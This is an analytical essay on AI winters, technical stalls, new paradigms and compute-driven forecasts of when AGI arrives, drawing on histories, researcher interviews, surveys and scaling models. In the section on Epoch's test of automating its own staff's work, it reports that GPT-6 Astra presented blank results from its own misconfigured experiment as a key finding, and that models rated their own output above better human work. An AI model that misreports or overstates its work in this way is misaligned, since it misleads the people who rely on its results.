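# AI winters, new paradigms and long timelines to AGI

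## What an AI winter, a stall and a paradigm are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. Nobody has built it, and forecasts of its arrival range from a year or two to many decades away. People who expect the later dates often point to the field's history. Since the 1950s, AI has gone through booms, when researchers promised thinking machines and sponsors funded their research, and slumps, when sponsors withdrew their funding.

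An AI winter is a lasting fall in funding for AI and interest in it. A stall is a period in which the best AI systems improve far more slowly than before, whether or not funding falls. People often use "winter" for both, which causes problems in forecasting because a stall delays AGI by definition, while a winter delays it only to the extent that the lost money and people would have produced progress.

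### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" goes back to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. Companies were rushing to sell expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with human specialists. The published transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), begins with Drew McDermott of Yale describing a "deep unease" among researchers with more than a few years in the field, who feared that expectations had risen too high.

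McDermott then sketched a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, collapses because its self-driving vehicles "fail to roll". Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers, goes nowhere. Every startup fails, the big companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter". *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, explains that the name played on "nuclear winter", because scientists were debating whether the soot from a nuclear war would cool the whole planet.

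The scenario starts with broken promises, which are different from a stall. A field can improve steadily and still fall far short of what it told its sponsors. Drew McDermott himself thought the worst case unlikely, as did most of the panel. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon considered four mistaken beliefs customers might hold, such as that a day's training is enough to build an AI system or that a finished system never errs. He argued that in each case disappointed customers would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the American military's research agency, expected government money to continue. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State foresaw an "AI dusk", a smaller and less fragile bubble. They were wrong about funding, which collapsed after 1987.

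Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried instead that the science would stall in the middle of a boom. An official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to fund. Schank saw able people leaving hard scientific problems to build products, and he used the phrase "dark ages" for a time when nobody did the science of AI.

### Three things that "winter" runs together

Funding, interest and the progress of AI systems often change together, but each has also changed without the others. Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) describes winters as periods when research funding dries up, companies shut down pilot projects, proposal writers avoid the word "AI" and articles appear on why the technology failed. This definition covers funding and interest but not how fast the best systems improve.

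In the 1970s, funding for AI fell but interest in it did not. In 1973 Congress barred the agency that became DARPA from paying for research without a direct military use, which affected the best-known AI laboratories because they had depended on the agency's money. Many histories call the years that followed the first AI winter. Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) disputes this using membership figures. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership is a rough gauge, since joining a society costs little and produces no research, but it probably would not have almost tripled if people had been abandoning the field.

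In the 1990s, funding for AI and interest in it fell while the systems got better. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), attendance at AI conferences dropped from its 1986 peak until about 1999, and grants became harder to win. Meanwhile, programs that learned the statistics of language from large collections of text displaced hand-written grammar rules. From 1996, commercial machines used neural networks to read the figures on cheques, and by the end of the decade a home computer could take usable dictation.

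Some of this work was funded all along because its sponsors did not think of it as AI. IBM, for example, never classed its speech recognition group as AI. In about 2005, when mentions of artificial intelligence in English-language books were still declining, IBM also began the project that became Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Counting uses of the term "artificial intelligence" therefore makes the winter look deeper than it was.

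The remaining case is a stall without a winter. Schank thought he was living through one in 1984, though he offered impressions rather than measurements. Passenger aircraft are a clearer example. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy economies, compares a possible stall in AI with the history of aircraft speeds. Speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound, but airlines kept buying aircraft and people kept flying. The paper allows that technical progress in AI could also stop while investment stays high.

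Other scenario writers differ on whether to treat these strands separately. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties, so it has two futures in which progress slows. In one, few organisations make much use of AI. In the other, many do, and AI disrupts the economy despite the slowdown. By contrast, in the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, technical limits and stalling American investment arrive together. That scenario is coherent, but it is only one of several combinations, and a reader who takes it for the standard case will look for a stall in the investment figures, where it may not show.

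Measuring ability directly is a better way to detect a stall. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Government Office for Science, using data from the evaluation organisation METR, gives a time horizon for software tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, both at a success rate of around 50%. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. If the next doubling took two years, that would be a stall on this measure, however much investors were spending. The measure covers only one kind of work, though, and an AI that fails half the time is not yet a substitute for a skilled person.

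The same figures show that the OECD scenario is out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and assumed that in a stall the time horizon for software would level off at 4 hours and stay there until 2030. Systems had passed 12 hours by the month the paper came out. A stall may still come, but it would start from a higher level than the paper assumed.

### Two routes to a stall

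Progress could stall because the methods run out or because the inputs do.

Current methods use large neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Developers first pretrain a network on a vast amount of data, mostly by having it predict the next piece of text. They then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good answers, and give it computing time to reason step by step before it replies. The first route to a stall is that these methods lack something AGI needs. Hobbs and colleagues name several candidates, including continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after release. If something essential is missing, a developer who spends ten times as much gets a better version of the same limited system, and the stall lasts until somebody finds the missing idea and turns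 it into working products.

On the second route, the recipe still works but nobody can keep scaling it up, because money, chips, electrical power or data run short. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that the cost of that computing power rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024. Five more years at that rate would multiply the cost of a training run by about 170. Government restrictions or public hostility could cause the same kind of shortage by holding back data centres or investment.

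A shortage of inputs alone would probably slow progress without halting it, because researchers also learn to do more with the same hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer whose budget never grew could still do the equivalent of nearly three times as much training each year as the year before. The pace might not hold. Hobbs and colleagues raise the possibility that discovering more efficient methods itself depends on ever larger experiments.

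One route can also lead to another. Investors who see smaller gains from each larger model may stop paying for the next one, and with less computing power researchers can test fewer new ideas. From outside, the slowdown would look much the same whichever cause came first. The best evidence would be the result of a much larger training run by a developer who could still afford one. Large gains would suggest that a shortage of inputs had caused the slowdown, while small gains would suggest that progress depended on an idea no one had found yet.

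### How large a change counts as a new paradigm

People who think an idea is missing usually say that AGI needs a "new paradigm". A paradigm is the basic method that most work in a field builds on. AI has had several. Senator traces the field from logic through expert systems and statistical learning to the deep learning of the 2010s and the transformer of 2017. Some of these changes were much larger than others, and the most recent ones are not separate, since the transformer is a type of deep learning.

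The transformer is a neural network design that calculates how relevant each piece of a text is to the others. It is part of deep learning, the practice of training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Deep learning is one way of using neural networks, which are much older. Haigh describes an early one, the Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s, which had a 400-pixel camera and a single layer of 512 adjustable weights.

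Replacing the transformer would be the smallest of these changes. A laboratory that found a better architecture could keep its chips, data, training methods and nearly all its staff, and might switch within one generation of models. Replacing deep learning with another way of making networks learn would be more disruptive, because the training software, the specialised chips and much of the know-how are based on the current method. Abandoning neural networks altogether would be as large a change as their adoption, when weights learned from data replaced rules written by hand.

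Large breaks with a field's main method happen slowly, partly for social reasons. The field trains its students in that method and stops teaching the others. Haigh recounts that Elaine Rich, in her 1983 textbook, wrote two sentences about networks that learn from a random starting point, to explain why she would not discuss them. The people who later revived neural networks worked largely outside the leading AI departments.

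People who agree that AGI needs a new paradigm can still disagree by decades about when it will arrive, because they may count paradigms differently. Hobbs and colleagues describe the training of models to reason, which took off in 2024, as a notable departure from the previous paradigm. By that standard, a new paradigm comes along every few years, and needing another one is little reason to expect a long delay. If only the move from hand-written rules to neural networks counts, the field has had one such change in its whole history, and the wait for the next could be much longer.

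### Timelines and their tails

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived. Its long tail is the probability the forecaster gives to dates far beyond the median. Both depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then.

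Suppose the hazard rate is 10% every year. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after *n* years is then 0.9ⁿ. That is 53% after six years and 48% after seven, so the median falls in the seventh year. The chance is still 12% after twenty years and 4% after thirty, so even a forecaster who expects AGI fairly soon has to allow for it taking more than two decades.

Real forecasts also span a wide range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that expert forecasts commonly have heavy tails and that even people with short timelines give real weight to much later dates. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord put his own median at 2038 but would not rule out arrival within nine months. His date is for "transformative AI", which he defines as AI able to take over the world and at least double the pace of science, not for AGI as defined above.

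A possible stall mainly affects the tail of the distribution. It has little effect on the median, because in most futures with a stall, AGI already arrives after the median date. If the median is 2035, delaying AGI from 2050 to 2080 in those futures doesn't change it. In the example above, if a stall after the seventh year cuts the hazard rate from 10% to 2%, the median stays in the seventh year, because half the probability comes before the stall. But the chance of no AGI within twenty years rises from 12% to 37%.

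This holds as long as the stall is the less likely outcome or starts late. If someone thinks progress will probably stall within a year or two, their median date for AGI falls inside the stall, and their expected date depends mostly on how long stalls last.

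## The view that present methods lack something fundamental

Some of the best-known researchers in AI think present methods will fall short of AGI. They accept that a bigger model with more training data will have more skills. But people can also learn a new skill from very little experience and cope with situations nobody prepared them for, and these researchers doubt that more data and computing power will give a machine those abilities. They disagree about what is missing and when someone will find it, and several expect AGI within twenty years.

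### World models

Yann LeCun thinks language models handle strings of symbols well but will never reach real intelligence, because they do not understand the physical world. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks. After 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he left to build an alternative to language models at his own company, AMI Labs, for which he raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

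LeCun supports this with arithmetic reported in a Chinese news article, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100 and says it is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes, or about 115 terabytes, from vision alone. By this estimate, training on nearly all public internet text gives a model only about as much data as a small child has already seen.

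LeCun also cited driving as evidence. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but said that most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict than language.

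LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that learns physical regularities and cause and effect. Given the present situation and a possible action, it predicts what would happen next, so a planner can compare actions and pick the one with the best predicted outcome. His designs predict a simplified description of the next moment instead of every pixel, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable and rarely matter. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that the current paradigm would last another three to five years.

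LeCun's arithmetic is weaker than it looks because it counts bytes rather than how much a learner can get from them. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so 100 terabytes of it may contain much less new information than 100 terabytes of text. Children born blind also grow up with normal general intelligence, so the volume of visual data can't be what matters. They still touch things and move around, so LeCun could be right that a mind needs experience of the world. But leading models no longer train on text alone.

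It is also unclear how much AGI depends on physical understanding. A system that drives very badly could still do most of the cognitive work people do at desks. LeCun's concession about programming and mathematics is relevant because AI research consists largely of both.

### Deep learning joined with symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, would combine neural networks with explicit rules of the kind earlier AI researchers used. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* contrasts him with LeCun. Marcus expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with something else, while LeCun thinks it may still be a deep learning system, though not a language model.

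Multiplication illustrates what Marcus thinks is missing. The rule for long multiplication works on numbers of any length. A network that learns from examples tends to do well on numbers like the ones in its training data and fail on much longer ones. More training examples would make the failures rarer, but the network still wouldn't have the rule. Marcus thinks the same weakness leads language models to invent facts and reason unreliably.

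This proposal may require the smallest change to current practice. Language models now routinely write a program, run it and read the result, and the program is a symbolic system. Marcus argued in a July 2025 essay that such tools had proved him right. But if they count as the hybrid he wanted, it arrived without any stall in AI progress. His view implies a long delay only if AGI needs a deeper combination, with symbols built into the model's own reasoning, and it is hard to say what test would show that it does. In late 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not manage most of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

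### Generalisation and learning on the job

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main problem is generalisation, meaning how well a system handles cases unlike those in its training. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that a student who also does well but practises for only 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

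Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, estimates how much more practice AI needs than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated human games of the strategy game StarCraft II, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. Some leading players suspected that its win rate levelled off because its play stayed fixed while repeat opponents learned how to beat it.

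Bouchard argues that more data can't make up for such slow learning. For many skills the data don't exist. There are hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, for example. In other fields the work changes before anyone could collect enough examples. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000.

The StarCraft comparison cannot support nearly that much confidence. AlphaStar knew only one game, while a human player brings years of general experience to the first match. A language model also starts with broad general knowledge, and it can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. The fair comparison is between a pretrained model and an adult who are both new to a task, and that ratio may be very different from 2,500.

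Patel's own candidate is continual learning. He wrote in June 2025 that he had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, and that their failure to improve was a bigger problem than their initial ability. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one. No one would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it can keep notes about a job but doesn't build up skill as an employee does. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

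Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a more sweeping criticism. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that use more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge, and supporters of scaling often cite it. But in a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models learn to imitate what people say and have no goal in the world that would let them check whether they were right. He wants systems that act, see what happens and keep learning throughout their lives. On this view, a bigger language model still depends on human knowledge, and systems that learn from experience will eventually overtake it. In earlier talks, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040.

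Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing language models with human brains. Humans invented language, science and industry without a more advanced species to copy, and Byrnes doubts that language models could do the equivalent without new human data. He expects that a different, more brain-like learning method will. In a 2025 essay, he argued that this method might be fairly simple and need little computing power, so it could go from obscurity to superhuman ability very quickly. If he is right, a long plateau in language models would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

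AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm. Sutskever's range begins in 2030, and Patel's even-odds date is 2032, six years before Toby Ord's median for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten accepts for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, but denies that AGI must then be far away.

### What an impressive result can prove

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, answers an obvious objection to all of these critics, which is that AI keeps doing impressive things. He thinks such results are weak evidence that AGI is near. When a person passes a hard law exam, we can reasonably infer that they can learn other difficult things, because a general ability to learn probably lies behind the result. A model may do just as well by drawing on an enormous amount of human writing about law, in which case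 its result doesn't support the same inference.

The argument also applies to whole waves of progress. A new method gives researchers new parts to tinker with, and for years the tinkering produces one success after another. A wave in which researchers will run out of ideas before reaching AGI can look much like one that will lead to AGI. Forecasters have little beyond intuition for turning how impressed they are into a probability.

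An impressive result is strong evidence that the current wave of AI will reach AGI only if a wave that will fall short would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose someone gives the current wave a 10% chance of reaching AGI, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks a wave on course for AGI would produce the result with probability 0.95. If a wave that will fall short would produce it with probability 0.5, then by Bayes' rule the result multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, which raises the probability from 10% to only about 17%. If a wave that will fall short would produce it with probability 0.05, the result multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the probability to about 68%.

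These numbers are invented, but they show where the argument is vulnerable. A success should change many minds if critics had said it was impossible without the missing idea, but few if they had expected it anyway. Benson-Tilsen has put the chance of AGI in the next ten to fifteen years or so at 3% to 10%. He also thinks people have been too quick to drop plans that take decades to produce results. Developments that would support an estimate that low include scaling that no longer produces new abilities, costs that nobody can afford, and a year or two without a significant breakthrough.

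### What researchers said in the AAAI survey

Doubts about scaling were common among researchers in early 2025. In a survey for the AAAI (2025) presidential panel report on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). About 53% were from North America (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

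The question's wording is ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so the 76% doubted existing methods as a whole. But respondents may have disagreed about whether training models to reason, then only months old, counted as a current approach. "Unlikely" could mean a 40% chance to one person and 5% to another. The question also did not ask how long it would take to find whatever was missing, so Sutskever and Bouchard could both have answered "unlikely" while expecting very different dates.

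The sample leaned towards academics, whose job is to look for new ideas. Company researchers have the opposite incentive, so a sample with more of them would not necessarily be more reliable. The survey's age is a bigger problem, because the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person several hours. The survey is good evidence that belief in a missing idea was mainstream then, but it can't show what the same people think at the end of 2026.

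The panel consisted of 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder, it identified gaps in long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Researchers can now test for some of these.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's staff. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

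Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, judged by the standards graders would apply to a colleague. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

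GPT-6 Astra showed what the models lacked when it ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A competent junior researcher might also have set the limit too low, but would probably have asked why a fifth of the results were blank.

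Epoch published a second round in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on that index. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

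These weaknesses are close to what Sutskever describes. The models did best where the task was well defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to judge what was worth doing. But a weakness can come from a missing idea or from training that hasn't yet covered that kind of work, and a single round of testing can't show which. If an idea were missing, scores should level off below the employee standard as models grow. The best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, so scores have not levelled off yet, though the period is too short and the tasks too few to establish a trend. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

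### Limits that fell and gaps that remain

Later models have overcome several limits that critics had called fundamental. In January 2022, LeCun told Lex Fridman in an interview that no text explains that pushing a table also moves an object on it, so even a distant successor of GPT-3 would never learn this from text. By 2023, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations. In November 2025, Bouchard wrote that language models had not produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field, and suspected that even a million times more data and computing power might not change this. Within a year, AI systems had proved long-open mathematical conjectures.

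Other limits have shrunk without disappearing. The AAAI panel's 2025 list included long-term planning, but AI can now complete much longer software tasks than it could then. Invented facts and simple blunders were once the standard evidence that language models were a dead end. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says that such errors no longer make up most of its remaining gaps. His definition of AGI is narrower than the one used here, requiring only that an AI match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer.

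Bouchard's prediction is the important one for the Bayesian example, because it specified in advance something a system without real generalisation shouldn't be able to do. Its failure counts against the strongest form of the view, that present methods can only rearrange what people have already written. It counts much less against Patel, who complained about learning on the job and never said models couldn't have a new idea.

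Several of the gaps that critics name can still be measured:

- **Coping with unfamiliar situations.** ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive reasoning test that puts a model in new environments without telling it the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and nearly 100% with a custom adapter, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Some of the gap therefore came from the software around the model.
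- **Playing a new game well.** Slay the Spire 2, a strategy card game, came out in 2026, so models have read less about it than about the original. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra wins 35% of games at the hardest setting, against an estimated 95% for top human players.
- **Inventing methods.** In a test by Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the best attempt to devise a new training technique achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human one.
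- **Driving.** LeCun's level 5 car still doesn't exist. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have approved.

More critics point to the lack of continual learning than to any other gap, and it is the one these tests measure least well. Epoch gave each model a single attempt, whereas a new employee would get comments on the first draft and do better on the second. A direct test would be to keep a model in one job for six months, correct its work as a manager would, and compare its improvement with that of a person hired on the same day. If the model improved as much as the person, Patel would lose his main reason for expecting a delay. If it was still making the same mistakes in the sixth month as in the first week, and larger models did no better, that would be much stronger evidence of a missing idea than any of the scores above.

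## The view that progress stalls when money and computing power stop growing

Progress could slow even if no idea is missing, because nobody can afford to keep scaling up present methods. People who hold this view attribute most of AI's recent improvement to developers buying more and more computing power. They think this growth can't last, because a budget that triples every year is 243 times larger after five years. If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2030, they expect growth in computing power to slow and AI progress to slow with it, which would spread the remaining probability of AGI over decades.

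### What happens when budgets stop growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimated the size of the slowdown from the hardware behind leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. It was due to get 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026 at a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Together, those chips would have about 160 times the computing speed of the GPT-4 hardware, a 3.55-fold increase each year for four years.

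Some of this growth comes from better chips, since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year. The rest comes from bigger budgets. A leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the Abilene system cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible, but that nobody would pay the 2030 figure unless AI had become far more capable by then.

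Once budgets stop growing, computing power for training grows only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4-fold a year. Because growth compounds, this is nearly four times slower than the earlier 3.55-fold a year (ln 3.55 / ln 1.4 ≈ 3.8). Computing power would grow about 2,000-fold (3.55⁶) from 2022 to 2028. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take until about 2050.

The effect on a timeline can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in computing power has a 15% chance of producing AGI if earlier increases have not. If computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years, and the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not already, is about 9%. At 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 6.8 years and that chance is a little over 2%. If AGI has not arrived when the slowdown begins, it would take another 29 years to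 have an even chance of arriving, compared with 8 years at the old pace. Better algorithms would shorten both waits.

Nesov expected text to run short at about the same time. Many leading models use only a small part of their network for each token, which saves computing power but requires more data. He estimated that such a model trained on the $140 billion system might need 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets developers had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion. Repeating text about 5 times does little harm, and up to 15 repetitions still help somewhat, but even 15 passes through 40 trillion tokens would supply less than half of what the model might need. Developers could train on video instead, or spend the computing power on reinforcement learning. In 2025, Nesov was unsure whether reinforcement learning created new abilities or mainly brought out those the pretrained model already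 had. Proofs of long-open conjectures since then make the second possibility harder to defend.

Readers of the essay argued for a milder and later slowdown. One pointed out that chip factories would keep expanding after budgets levelled off, and estimated that computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 23. Another expected AI progress to lag behind computing power, because researchers need time to learn how to use larger systems. If growth in computing power slowed sharply by 2029, the effect would then become obvious in AI systems only in 2031 or 2032.

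### Larger data centres take longer to build

Growth in computing power could also slow while investors are still willing to pay more. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Edelman and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) examines the time between planning an AI project and releasing the resulting product. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a project that needs its own chip factory takes years.

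| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

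Investors could avoid repeated waits by committing a trillion dollars at the start, but Edelman and Ho think this unlikely because nobody knows what the returns will be. Investors are more likely to pay for one expansion, see what its products earn and then decide about the next. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the lead time, so each round takes longer than the last. In 2025 OpenAI had computing power worth over $15 billion, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

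The largest developers have not slowed down yet. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's spending on computing power is now tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. This is partly because they can rent data centres that other companies have finished. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which its rival xAI had built in 122 days. But developers can speed up this way only while other companies have suitable computing power to give up.

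### From computing power to ability

A slowdown in computing power matters only as much as AI progress depends on it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of that dependence. It uses these quantities:

- *Y* is the time horizon at a 50% success rate.
- *C* is the computing power that developers use to train a model.
- *E* is the computing power that they use for experiments.
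- *A* is the quality of their algorithms. If *A* doubles, a training run achieves as much as one with twice the computing power did before.

The model starts from the assumption that ability depends on "effective" computing power, which is the actual amount multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

Y = F(AC)

F can be any smooth function. Write g(X) for the growth rate of a quantity X, meaning the rate at which its logarithm rises. Write γ for the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective computing power rises by 1%. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

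g(Y) = γ [g(A) + g(C)]

The next equation, which economists use to describe research, says how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that g(A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and their progress slows. If they improve too slowly, the reverse happens and their progress speeds up. The rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means β g(A) = λ g(E), or

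g(A) = (λ/β) g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months when computing power is growing as fast as it has been. They then assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the total, so that C, E and E + C all grow at the same rate. Substituting this into the equation for g(Y) gives

g(Y) = γ (1 + λ/β) g(E + C)

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and total computing power both grew at roughly steady rates. If λ and β are fixed, γ must also have been steady, which requires F to be a power law, with Y proportional to (AC)^γ. As long as the power law holds, the growth rate of the time horizon stays proportional to that of computing power.

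Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months. If the exponential growth rate of computing power halves, the time horizon's growth rate halves too, so its doubling time rises to 14 months. Halving an exponential growth rate reduces the yearly multiple to its square root, so a quantity that used to grow 3.3-fold a year would now grow 1.8-fold.

This model is more pessimistic than a simple extrapolation of past progress in algorithms, which implies that a developer with a fixed budget would still make rapid progress. In the model, better algorithms come from larger experiments, so progress on them gradually slows towards a halt when computing power is fixed. Whitfill and colleagues give estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, almost half the benefit of more computing power comes through better algorithms.

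### The evidence for the model and its forecasts

If γ is constant, models that share algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training computing power. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes. For Llama they ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores.

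A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the bigger ones. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope of 0.454 means ten times the computing power multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

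Two families from 2024 are weak evidence for a law about the best models of the 2030s, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive. Some flattening remained after the adjustment. When they let γ fall as computing power rises, the fit improved again, to 0.972, and the forecast delays became much longer.

The forecasts use OpenAI's 2025 projections of its own spending, which ran to 2030, and extend them at the 2029–2030 growth rate. On these figures, computing power grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. AI completes tasks that take a person one month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years, because more of the progress towards this harder milestone takes place after the slowdown. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years, or by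 seven if γ falls as computing power rises.

### Researchers, human and artificial

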